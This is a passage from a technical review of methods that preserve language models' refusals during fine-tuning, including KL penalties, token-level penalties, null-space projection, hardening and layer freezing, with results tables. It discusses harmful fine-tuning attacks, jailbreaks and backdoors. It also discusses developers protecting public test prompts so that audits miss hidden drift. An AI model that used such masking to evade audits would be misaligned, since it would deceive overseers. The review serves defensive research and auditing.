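
$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{align}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

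A penalty on the task data limits changes in how the model does the task, and affects refusals only indirectly. If D<sub>align</sub> contains harmful requests, a penalty on it directly limits changes in refusals, but not in the model's other responses. A small value of L<sub>align</sub> means that the original and fine-tuned models behave alike on the prompts in D<sub>align</sub>, but they may still differ on others.

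The penalty is also closely related to mixing. If the original model writes the answers in the safety data, the expected training loss on a prompt x is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The last term, the entropy of the original model's answers, doesn't depend on θ. Training on the original model's own refusals therefore amounts to a KL penalty on the same prompts, plus some sampling noise. The methods differ when the refusals come from another source, such as GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment. The model then learns that source's style along with the refusal. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* adds that a written refusal specifies only one correct word at each step, while the penalty uses the original model's probabilities for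 every possible word.

Zhang and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. When the model being fine-tuned rewrote the BeaverTails answers, Llama's share of unsafe answers fell from 59.2% to 21.5%, close to the level with no safety data. The share rose from 7.5% to 12.2% when the model rewrote the Aegis answers, which were better to begin with.

Protection does extend somewhat beyond the chosen prompts. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, users who proposed an answer were always right, so the model always confirmed it. The model then started agreeing with users who were wrong, about math but also capital cities and medicine. The researchers tried to prevent this with examples in which an assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. Only corrections about greatest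 common divisors protected the model on that subject, although results varied considerably between runs.

A toy experiment by the same researchers shows how protection spreads. They taught a model a rule that linked positions on a grid to colors, with trigger words from several categories. They then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions, and accuracy in every other category fell from 100% to zero. Mixing in examples with one word from another category mostly restored performance on that word alone. Using five words from the category restored more of that category and also helped some categories missing from the added data.

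An auditor needs more than the public prompt sets, since a developer might have used those for protection. A model could match its original on HarmBench and still have drifted on newly written requests, unfamiliar phrasings or other languages. An auditor with both versions could also compute the KL divergence between them. A very close match on public safety prompts and a much looser one on similar new prompts would suggest that training had protected the public set. This test is proposed, not established, and it would reveal the method but not why anyone used it.

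The KL penalty is less likely than mixing to increase over-refusal, because it pulls the model toward its original refusal probability and does not push it to refuse more often than before. When the penalty is applied to the task data, the visible sign may instead be that the model fails, for no apparent reason, to learn whatever contradicts the original model.

### Penalizing changes only in refusal words

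Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* that a weak uniform KL penalty can let the words that begin refusals become less likely, which reduces safety, while a strong one can keep every word's probability so close to the original that the model can't learn the task, as in the swapped arithmetic. Their method, PACT, penalizes changes only in a small set of "safety tokens."

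To find these tokens, they ran a post-trained model and its raw predecessor on harmful prompts and ranked every token by how much more probable it was, on average, in the post-trained model. The top ten for Qwen2.5-7B included "I," "cannot" and "provide," but also "or" and "but." The penalty then becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in S} q_0(v)\,\log\frac{q_0(v)}{q(v)}$$

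S is the set of safety tokens, and T is the number of positions in the training answer. At each position t, q<sub>0</sub> and q are the original and new models' probabilities over S, and q<sub>0</sub> gives extra weight to tokens that ranked higher.

To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers raised the probability of 50 of them in the raw Qwen model. Its share of unsafe answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. A model pushed toward "I" and "cannot" will naturally write refusals, so the drop is limited evidence of the tokens' importance. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the unsafe share only from 33.5% to 41.5%, so most of the model's safe answers didn't depend on them.

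The researchers also built up the method one step at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, with openly harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The original model gave unsafe answers to 7% of HarmBench prompts, and plain fine-tuning raised this to 95%.

| Penalty (each row adds to the one above) | Unsafe answers on HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL over all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
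| Safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| More weight on higher-ranked tokens | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Reference predictions made without the prompt | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Less of this correction later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens, the idea in the paper's title, gained only four points. Weighting the tokens gained more, and correcting the reference model gained by far the most. During training, both models predict each word from the prompt and the answer so far. When the answer is harmful, its opening makes even the original model less likely to refuse, so the original becomes a poor reference. PACT therefore blends in predictions that the original model makes from the answer alone.

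This correction addresses openly harmful training data, which an insider with a subtle agenda might never use. When the news data contained no harmful examples, plain fine-tuning raised the unsafe share only from 7% to 8%, so PACT had hardly any drift to prevent. It brought the share to 6% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) provides better evidence about harmless data. Its simpler method penalizes squared changes in the model's raw scores for "I," "cannot" or "can't." After one pass over Alpaca, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA gave harmful answers 31.7% of the time. Penalizing changes to the score for "I" alone kept the rate at 0%, the same as before fine-tuning. After training on only harmful examples, the rate was 62.3% with plain LoRA and still 0% with the penalty.

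Wang, Shi and colleagues also compared PACT with mixing in safety examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the news data with harmful examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 84.5% of HarmBench prompts when they mixed in 500 safe examples, and to 1.0% when they used PACT. Mixing kept task accuracy three points higher than PACT did. One unselected set of 500 examples is a weak baseline, given how much the choice of safety examples mattered in Zhang and colleagues' study.

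Token-level penalties give little assurance about refusals that don't use the protected words. They act on the training examples rather than on a separate set of harmful requests, and they protect a short list of mostly English words. A refusal in Portuguese, or one that explains a danger without saying "I cannot," might get no direct protection. Bach and Tran themselves say that token constraints may not be enough for comprehensive safety.

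These methods can also make a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. PACT reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe answers on HarmBench from 9.5% before fine-tuning to 0% after training on math problems and harmful examples. In Bach and Tran's experiments, a Llama-3 model's unsafe answers fell from 12.7% to 4.0% after training on harmful data alone. An auditor who watches only for falling refusals would count both models as improved, although training on harmful examples doesn't explain why a model would become safer.

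## Keeping weight updates away from safety-related directions

Another family of methods restricts the weight update itself. If only some weight changes affect refusals, a developer who can identify those changes can block them and let the model learn its new task through the others.

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers called an activation, by a weight matrix W. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, so the layer's output changes by ΔWx. If every row of ΔW is orthogonal to x (at right angles to it), the output does not change, however large ΔW is.

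A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. A safety subspace would be a small one that accounts for a model's safety behavior. Two findings give some reason to expect one. Guo and colleagues found nearly half of the measured sensitivity of refusals along a single direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact.

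Researchers have looked for safety subspaces in the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, and in the activations that harmful prompts produce.

### Comparing aligned and unaligned weights

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of a raw text predictor from those of its post-trained version, one layer at a time. Developers of open models often publish both versions, so the method needs no safety data. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it computes

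$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The product ĈΔW is the part of the update that lies along the directions in V. Safe LoRA replaces a layer's full update with this part if the two differ too much, and otherwise leaves the update unchanged. About 11% of layers needed this correction in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

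Safe LoRA keeps updates *inside* the alignment directions, on the assumption that movement along them is safe. *AsFT* (2025) rests on the same assumption but penalizes movement in other directions during training. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks the parts of an update outside the alignment directions instead of deleting them.

The difference V contains everything that post-training taught the model, including how to hold a conversation, so its directions aren't specific to safety. How much the projection itself contributes is also unclear. If V is square and has full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster approximation, VV<sup>T</sup>/‖V‖, which isn't a true projection because it rescales each direction according to how far post-training moved the weights along it. After training on purely harmful data, the approximation gave a harmfulness score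 of 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.18 for the exact formula. The method may therefore work partly by making updates smaller.

### Finding directions from harmful prompts

The alternative is to record what happens inside the model when it refuses. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, derive the constraint as follows:

1. Run the original model on harmful prompts that it correctly refuses. Record the inputs to a chosen layer and make them the columns of a matrix X.
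2. Require that the layer's outputs on these inputs stay the same: (W + ΔW)X = WX, or ΔWX = 0.
3. Compute C = XX<sup>T</sup>, which stays the same size however many prompts X contains. For any direction v, v<sup>T</sup>Cv = ‖X<sup>T</sup>v‖², so this quantity is zero exactly when v is orthogonal to every recorded input.
4. Use singular value decomposition to write C = UΛU<sup>T</sup>. The columns of U are mutually orthogonal directions, and the diagonal entries of Λ measure how strongly the harmful inputs vary along each. Keep only the directions with entries below a small threshold, and call them Û.
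5. Form the projection matrix Π = ÛÛ<sup>T</sup> and replace each update ΔW with ΔWΠ.

The result is (W + ΔWΠ)X ≈ WX. The equality is approximate because the harmful inputs may still vary slightly along the remaining directions. These directions approximately form the null space of the harmful inputs, so researchers call the technique null-space projection.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and one output. Fine-tuning produces the update ΔW = (3, 4), and one harmful prompt produces the activation x = (1, 0). Without protection, the output on that prompt changes by 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The steps above give

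$$C = \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Pi = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W\,\Pi = (0,\ 4)$$

The harmful input has no component along the second axis, so the update can have any size along that axis. The output on that input now changes by 0 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 0.

On another input, (0.6, 0.8), the original update changes the output by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.0. The projected update still changes it by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. On the input (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the harmful prompt, the change is 4 with or without projection.

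The remaining 3.2 lets the model learn if (0.6, 0.8) comes from a math problem, but it is unprotected drift if (0.6, 0.8) comes from a harmful request in an unfamiliar language. The calculation cannot distinguish the two cases because the constraint protects only the inputs used to build it and, to a lesser degree, similar inputs. It does not limit how the model compares two suppliers or summarizes a politician's record.

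Even for the recorded prompts, the protection can fail if changes in earlier layers alter a layer's input. Peng and colleagues write the change in a layer's output, before its nonlinear step, as approximately

$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0$$

where W<sub>0</sub> and h<sub>0</sub> are the original weights and input. Projection removes only the second term. Suppose earlier layers shift the harmful prompt's activation from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). The projected update then changes the output by 2.4, and the original weights respond to the shift as well. Exact projection of every trainable matrix would prevent this on the recorded prompts, because each layer would pass on the same values as before. Approximate or partial projection would not.

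Peng and colleagues therefore also penalize changes in internal features linked to refusal. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation using a few features from a large set. After fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 52.5% of the time on average without protection and 10.8% with both projection and the penalty. Average task accuracy was 85% either way. For Mistral-7B, the unsafe share fell less, from 64.5% to 24.2%. Projection alone beat most competing methods, and adding the penalty improved the results further. The tests used only openly harmful prompts and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

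### Projection during training

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to low-rank adapters. Its method, GuardSpace, replaces W + BA with W′ + BAP, where P is a null-space projector and W′ is the original matrix with a small correction so that the model starts out unchanged. Because the projector is in place throughout training, the adapter can learn the task only in the permitted directions. GuardSpace also initializes the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts.

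The researchers built the projector from 520 prompts and tested the models on other harmful prompts. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on school math mixed with different shares of harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, 2.4% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, and it solved 13.8% of the math problems.

| Method | Unsafe answers, no harmful data | Unsafe answers, 10% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 20% harmful data | Math accuracy, 20% harmful data |
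|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 24.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 24.0% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 14.4% | 20.8% | 24.8% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA had the same unsafe share and math accuracy as plain LoRA, presumably because no layer crossed its threshold for correction. It therefore did nothing about the drift that ordinary fine-tuning causes, which GuardSpace almost eliminated. As with PACT, the results without harmful data matter most for masking.

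The projector accounts for nearly all of GuardSpace's protection. With 10% harmful data, removing it raised the unsafe share from 3.6% to 52.0%, while removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%. When the projector was built from 120 prompts, the unsafe share was 24.8%, and with more than 220 it settled between 4% and 6%. A few hundred prompts were enough to protect against other public test prompts, which suggests that such prompts produce similar activations. These tests don't show whether the protection would cover requests written to be unlike them.

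### Protecting individual weights in new coordinates

Null-space projection blocks a direction for every output of a layer. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, protect single numbers instead, after rewriting the weights in different coordinates. Their method, WSR-Tune, records activations on harmful prompts and their refusals, finds the directions U as in step 4 above, and computes

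$$\widetilde{W} = WU$$

Each entry of this new matrix gives one output's response to one direction in U. The method then scores every entry by how much changing it affects the model's loss on the safety examples, freezes the top 10%, and trains the rest. In the two-dimensional example, freezing the first entry would turn the update (3, 4) into (0, 4), just as projection did. In a real layer, each output can have a different set of protected directions. The next section covers a cruder alternative, freezing entire layers.

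Kim and colleagues tested the models with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The table shows the average of the four success rates. The Llama-3.1 model was trained on competition math, and the others were trained on school math.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
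|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The improvement was large for the two older models and small for the others, which had less drift to prevent. Much of the improvement came from choosing which weights to freeze. For Llama-2-7B, freezing the most important weights in the ordinary coordinates cut attack success to 9.2%, with accuracy of 40.4%. Changing coordinates lowered attack success by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points.

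The comparison also shows that testing only direct requests can miss a model's vulnerability to other attacks. SN-Tune, an older method that freezes individual safety-related neurons, left Llama-2-7B with an average attack success rate of 27.2%, worse than ordinary fine-tuning, even though none of the direct requests succeeded.

### The objection that safety has no separate subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the assumption behind many of these methods. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took candidate safety subspaces from the strongest directions in the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, and from the update produced by training on safety data alone.

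Ponkshe and colleagues first fine-tuned models separately on math problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside a candidate safety subspace. The subspace captured about the same share of both updates, although it should have captured more of the harmful one if it were specific to safety. Its strongest directions had larger effects than random directions, but they increased both math ability and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect in these directions.

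They then trained on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, and tried to remove the resulting harmfulness by projection, but this also reduced usefulness. In Llama-2 7B, training raised the share of math problems solved from 20% to 30% and the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. A projection based on half of the alignment directions lowered these figures to 25% and 2.15, and so did one based on a random subspace of the same size. In this model, the choice of directions made no difference, and the safety gain came from shrinking the update.

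Geometric comparisons supported the same conclusion. Harmful weight updates overlapped more with math updates than with alignment updates. Activations from math and harmful prompts also overlapped more than expected by chance, and activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more alike than those from a harmful set and a math set. In two Qwen models, neither a loss of general ability nor over-refusal explained the results.

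However, some of their figures suggest a partial separation. In the experiment with separate datasets, keeping the strongest half of the alignment directions in Llama-2 7B gave a math accuracy of 26% and a harmfulness score of 2.61, compared with 25% and 2.15 for a random subspace. The alignment directions therefore roughly doubled the increase in harmfulness from the starting point but barely changed the gain in accuracy. The smallest Llama model showed no such imbalance, so this is weak evidence at best.

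### How projection can work without a separate subspace

GuardSpace provides the best available evidence that a projection can reduce harmfulness without much loss of usefulness. With the same 20% share of harmful data, it reduced unsafe answers from 60.0% to 2.4% and left math accuracy almost unchanged.

Ponkshe and colleagues, like Safe LoRA, apply the projection to the left of the update, which limits the outputs the update can change, whereas GuardSpace applies it to the right, which limits the inputs the update responds to. The worked example has only one output, so multiplying from the left could only rescale the update (3, 4), reducing its effect on the harmful prompt and the other input in equal proportion. Multiplying from the right removed all the change on the harmful prompt and kept 64% of it on the other input. Real layers have thousands of outputs, so the contrast would be less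 extreme.

Results for *SaLoRA* (2025), which also restricts outputs, fit this explanation. SaLoRA keeps an adapter's outputs orthogonal to the model's original safety features. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that with only 5% harmful data, attacks succeeded 84% to 88% of the time on SaLoRA models, compared with 94% to 96% for plain LoRA. This evidence is only suggestive because the models and tests differed from GuardSpace's. With harmless data, SaLoRA raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 99%, while plain LoRA raised it to 95%.

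The methods also differ in when they apply the projection. Ponkshe and colleagues projected the updates after training, so the model lost whatever it had learned about math in the deleted directions. GuardSpace used its projector from the start of training, so the model could still learn another solution.

The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues reject the idea of a stable subspace that contains only safety, but they accept that researchers can find directions in a fixed model that strongly affect refusals. Null-space projection needs only enough directions that harmful prompts barely use and that the new task can use. Math inputs may overlap heavily with harmful ones, as long as they also have components in other directions, as the vector (0.6, 0.8) does.

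Kim and colleagues measured this kind of partial separation by calculating the share of the activations' total squared size that fell in the protected directions, using examples not used to choose those directions. The share was 53% for safety examples and 36% for math examples, a ratio of 1.48. In the ordinary coordinates, the same selection rule gave 32% and 29%, a ratio of 1.12. The new coordinates made the protection more selective, but the protected directions still included a good deal of what the model used for math.

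The degree of separation may also depend on how a model learned safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) finds that safety training with LoRA produces directions almost orthogonal to the model's main ones, with a similarity usually below 0.1, while full fine-tuning generally gives a similarity above 0.4. A projection that works well on one model could therefore hurt performance on another.

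A direct test would be to train models on the same contaminated data and compare projection on each side, during and after training, using random projectors of the same size as controls. GuardSpace's ablation compared its projector with no projector, not with a random one. If a random projector on the input side protected refusals equally well, the objection would also apply to the newer methods. If it did not, activations on harmful prompts would contain usable information about safety even without a separate safety subspace.

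### Whether the protection lasts

Springer and colleagues raise a different problem. An update may start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then bend toward them as training continues, because the slope of the training objective changes as the weights move. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γt² early in training, where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the task bends the path. The resulting loss of safety grows with the square of that distance:

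$$\text{loss of safety} \;\gtrsim\; \lambda\,(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

Here λ measures how sharply safety falls along those directions. By this formula, doubling the training time multiplies the minimum loss by 16, so damage could be nearly invisible at first and then appear quickly.

Springer and colleagues list null-space projection among the defenses that this process defeats, but their argument seems weaker against a fixed projector applied at every step, which removes movement in the protected directions before it can build up. The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions change as the model moves away from the version whose activations the developer recorded.

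Experiments partly support each view. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a model for eight passes over the data. Attack success stayed near its minimum with the projector, but climbed above 20% after six or seven passes without it. In the study by Peng and colleagues, however, the constraints improved safety without holding it steady. Larger training steps raised the unsafe share from 35% to 68% with both constraints, and from 53% to 80% with ordinary fine-tuning.

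*Safety Anchor* (2026) argues more broadly that a model can satisfy a constraint on its weights, gradients or internal states and still lose its safety. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case among guard models, which screen prompts for other AI systems. After harmless fine-tuning, WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, although its safety subspace had shifted less than those of the other two models tested and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts had grown slightly. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, with 77% of the change in its activations inside the safety subspace. Penalizing changes in that subspace brought the rate back to 75%. These rates come from only 20 prompts, so WildGuard's fall amounts to six changed answers.

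A stable safety subspace therefore does not prove that refusals are stable. As with the KL penalty, newly written requests test refusals better than prompts the developer may have used for protection. The projection might also leave a recognizable gap in the weight update, which an auditor could consider alongside other evidence in the model's weights.

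## Hardening a model in advance and freezing some of its layers

Projection restricts a weight update during fine-tuning or afterward. A developer can also train the model beforehand so that later updates disturb its refusals less. A cruder alternative is to freeze some of the model's layers, leaving their weights unchanged while the rest learn.

Researchers have tested both approaches mainly against people who want to remove a model's refusals. An insider masking a hidden agenda wants to keep those refusals, so a method that fails these tests could still work well for the insider.

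### Vaccine and the drift of internal representations

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) presented an early method for hardening a model in advance. The method was meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Such a company would harden the model once, before knowing what any customer's data contained.

The researchers first looked for what changes inside a model when it loses its safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers to harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, mixing in different shares of harmful examples. They ran the model on the same safety data before and after fine-tuning and recorded the output of each attention layer, which combines information from different words. They call the distance between the two recordings "harmful embedding drift."

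As the share of harmful examples grew, so did the drift and the model's harmful score, which is the share of its answers that a moderation model flags as unsafe. Accuracy on the movie reviews barely changed, so a customer who checked only their own task would not notice the lost safety. Huang and colleagues attribute that loss to the drift, but this experiment shows only that the two rise together.

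The drift is the change ΔWx that an update makes to a layer's output, but nobody knows ΔW at the hardening stage. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep giving safe answers when a small vector ε<sub>l</sub> disturbs the output of each layer l:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i;\ w, \epsilon)$$

Here w stands for the model's weights, each x<sub>i</sub> is a harmful prompt, y<sub>i</sub> is a safe answer, and L is the training loss, which is low when the safe answer is probable. The vector ε collects the disturbances to all layers, and ρ limits their combined size. The inner maximization finds the disturbance within that limit that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low despite it.

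Finding the exact worst disturbance would take too long, so Vaccine uses a linear approximation. If g<sub>l</sub> is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's output, a small disturbance raises the loss by about the sum of ε<sub>l</sub><sup>T</sup>g<sub>l</sub> over all layers. For a fixed total size, that sum is largest when the disturbance points along the gradient:

$$\epsilon_l^{*} = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g\|}, \qquad \|g\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \|g_k\|^2}$$

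Each training step then takes two passes through the model:

1. Run a batch of safety examples, compute the gradient at every layer, and use it to find ε*.
2. Run the batch again with ε* added to the layers' outputs, and update the weights to lower the disturbed loss.

Substituting ε* into the approximation gives a disturbed loss of about L + ρ‖g‖. Vaccine therefore amounts to ordinary safety training plus a penalty on how sensitive the safe answers are to changes in the model's internal states.

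In the researchers' own tests, where the customer's data included some harmful examples, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training. It also reduced accuracy on the customer's task by up to 1.8%.

### Targeted Vaccine and Booster

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that disturbing every layer worked worse than disturbing only some. They applied Vaccine to different numbers of layers in a 32-layer model, starting from the first. The harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.6% with about 20 layers disturbed and 23.75% with all 32.

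At every step, the method draws a few layers at random, with each layer's chance of selection proportional to the size of the gradient that harmful answers produce in it. It perturbs and trains those layers and freezes the others. It recalculates the probabilities from time to time. The method reduced memory use by 31.5% compared with Vaccine and lowered harmful scores by up to 8.2%.

The last ten or so layers had small gradients, so Liu and colleagues treat them as largely irrelevant to safety. This seems to conflict with the finding by Guo and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning disturbs refusals in layers near the output. Both could be right, because harmful and harmless data may affect different layers. If so, a method that selects layers by their response to harmful answers could fail to prevent refusal drift from harmless fine-tuning.

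Vaccine's objective uses only safe answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, added harmful ones. Let f(w) be the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and h(w) the loss on harmful answers, which is high when the model is unlikely to give them. A step of fine-tuning on harmful data lowers h. Booster simulates such a step during safety training and penalizes the drop:

$$\min_{w}\ f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

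The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α is the size of the simulated step. For small α, the bracket is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖, so the penalty favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. A model with such weights should learn little from the first harmful examples.

Each training step in Booster needs three passes, which compute the gradient of f, the gradient of h, and the gradient of h after the simulated step. An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, which the researchers leave out to save computing time. In their tests, Booster's average harmful score was up to 17.3% lower than Vaccine's.

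However, the simulated attack is only one step long. Flatness at the starting point is weak evidence about the slope after hundreds of steps, when the weights may have moved far from that point.

### How hardened models fared in later benchmarks

*TamperBench* applies Targeted Vaccine, Booster and five other hardening methods to Llama-3-8B, its post-trained version and Qwen3-8B, then attacks the hardened models. For each attack, it tries 40 combinations of training settings and keeps the most harmful model that passes its ability check. It grades answers with StrongREJECT, which scores compliance, specificity and persuasiveness together from 0 to 1.

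Booster made almost no difference with the settings recommended in its original paper. For the post-trained Llama model and Qwen, average scores after malicious attacks were within 0.04 of those without hardening. Targeted Vaccine seriously damaged the Llama models, reducing their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from between 38% and 46% to below 10%, about what guessing would achieve. Even so, their average harmfulness after attack was at least 0.70.

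The researchers then tuned Booster's settings against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that were 2% harmful. Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama model without post-training. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned models still scored at least 0.82. One would expect this pattern from a defense that flattens the loss only near the starting point.

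*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* includes the original Vaccine in its common benchmark, which measures resistance to backdoors rather than loss of refusals. The models had 1 to 4 billion parameters and no post-training, and the backdoors made them misclassify movie reviews or news articles that contained a trigger word. Vaccine cut one attack's success rate from 40% to 9.5% in one case but raised it from 20.7% to 40% in another. A second attack, tested on movie reviews, succeeded every time on all three hardened models.

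These results don't show whether Vaccine preserves refusals, because they concern misclassified reviews rather than lost refusals. Vaccine wasn't designed to stop backdoors, but the results do suggest that safety hardening can fail to prevent an unrelated hidden behavior.

### Locating and freezing "safety layers"

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that a model's refusals depend on a few identifiable layers. If so, freezing those layers would be an attractive defense. They identified a range of candidate layers by comparing how the model's internal states for malicious and ordinary questions diverge from layer to layer. To find the range's exact limits, they scaled the weights of these layers up or down and counted how often the model refused harmless questions.

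The result was a continuous band of layers in the middle of the network, such as layers 6 to 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper's method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes this band and trains everything else. In tests on ordinary instruction data and on backdoor data that contained nothing malicious, full fine-tuning destroyed refusals, while SPPFT largely preserved them.

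Knowing which layers are safety-sensitive can also help a developer clean the training data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the internal states of those layers to find examples that look harmless but weaken safety.

### Freezing tested against harmful data

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether finding the layers involved in refusals is enough to protect them. They attacked six post-trained models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, by training low-rank adapters on 5 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They repeated most experiments three times.

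To find out what the attack had left intact, they first trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the model's internal states before the attack, then applied it unchanged to the attacked model. Given one prompt of each kind, it ranked the harmful one higher 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and layer. A classifier given only the words of the prompts scored about 84%, so part of this success reflects vocabulary. Models without post-training separated the prompts almost as well as post-trained ones. Both results fit the routing account of Guo and colleagues.

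Next, Lee and colleagues copied the original model's complete internal state at one layer into the attacked model, for the prompt and for every word of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, while copying at layer 15 restored them to between 77% and 91%. The attacked model's upper layers could therefore still produce a refusal given the right input. This suggested defending a model by freezing every layer up to the depth where refusals returned.

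The defense failed on all six models. The table gives the ranges over three training runs with 100 harmful examples. An answer counts as a refusal if it is fluent and contains a standard refusal phrase. Llama Guard classified answers as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack, layers frozen | Unsafe answers after attack, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers after attack, layers frozen |
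|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B (based on Llama) | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

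When the researchers repeated the copying experiment on the frozen Llama model, refusals returned only at layer 27 or 28, instead of at layer 15 as before. With the lower layers frozen, training had suppressed refusals through the upper ones. The original measurement had correctly located the damage from one attack, but damage was also possible in other layers.

Freezing the layers that Li and colleagues had published did no better. When Lee and colleagues tried this on four models, refusal rates fell from at least 93% before the attack to between 0% and 19% after it. Freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere gave similar results. They also tested a method for repairing models after fine-tuning, but attackers who knew how it worked could defeat it.

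### Small amounts of harmful data

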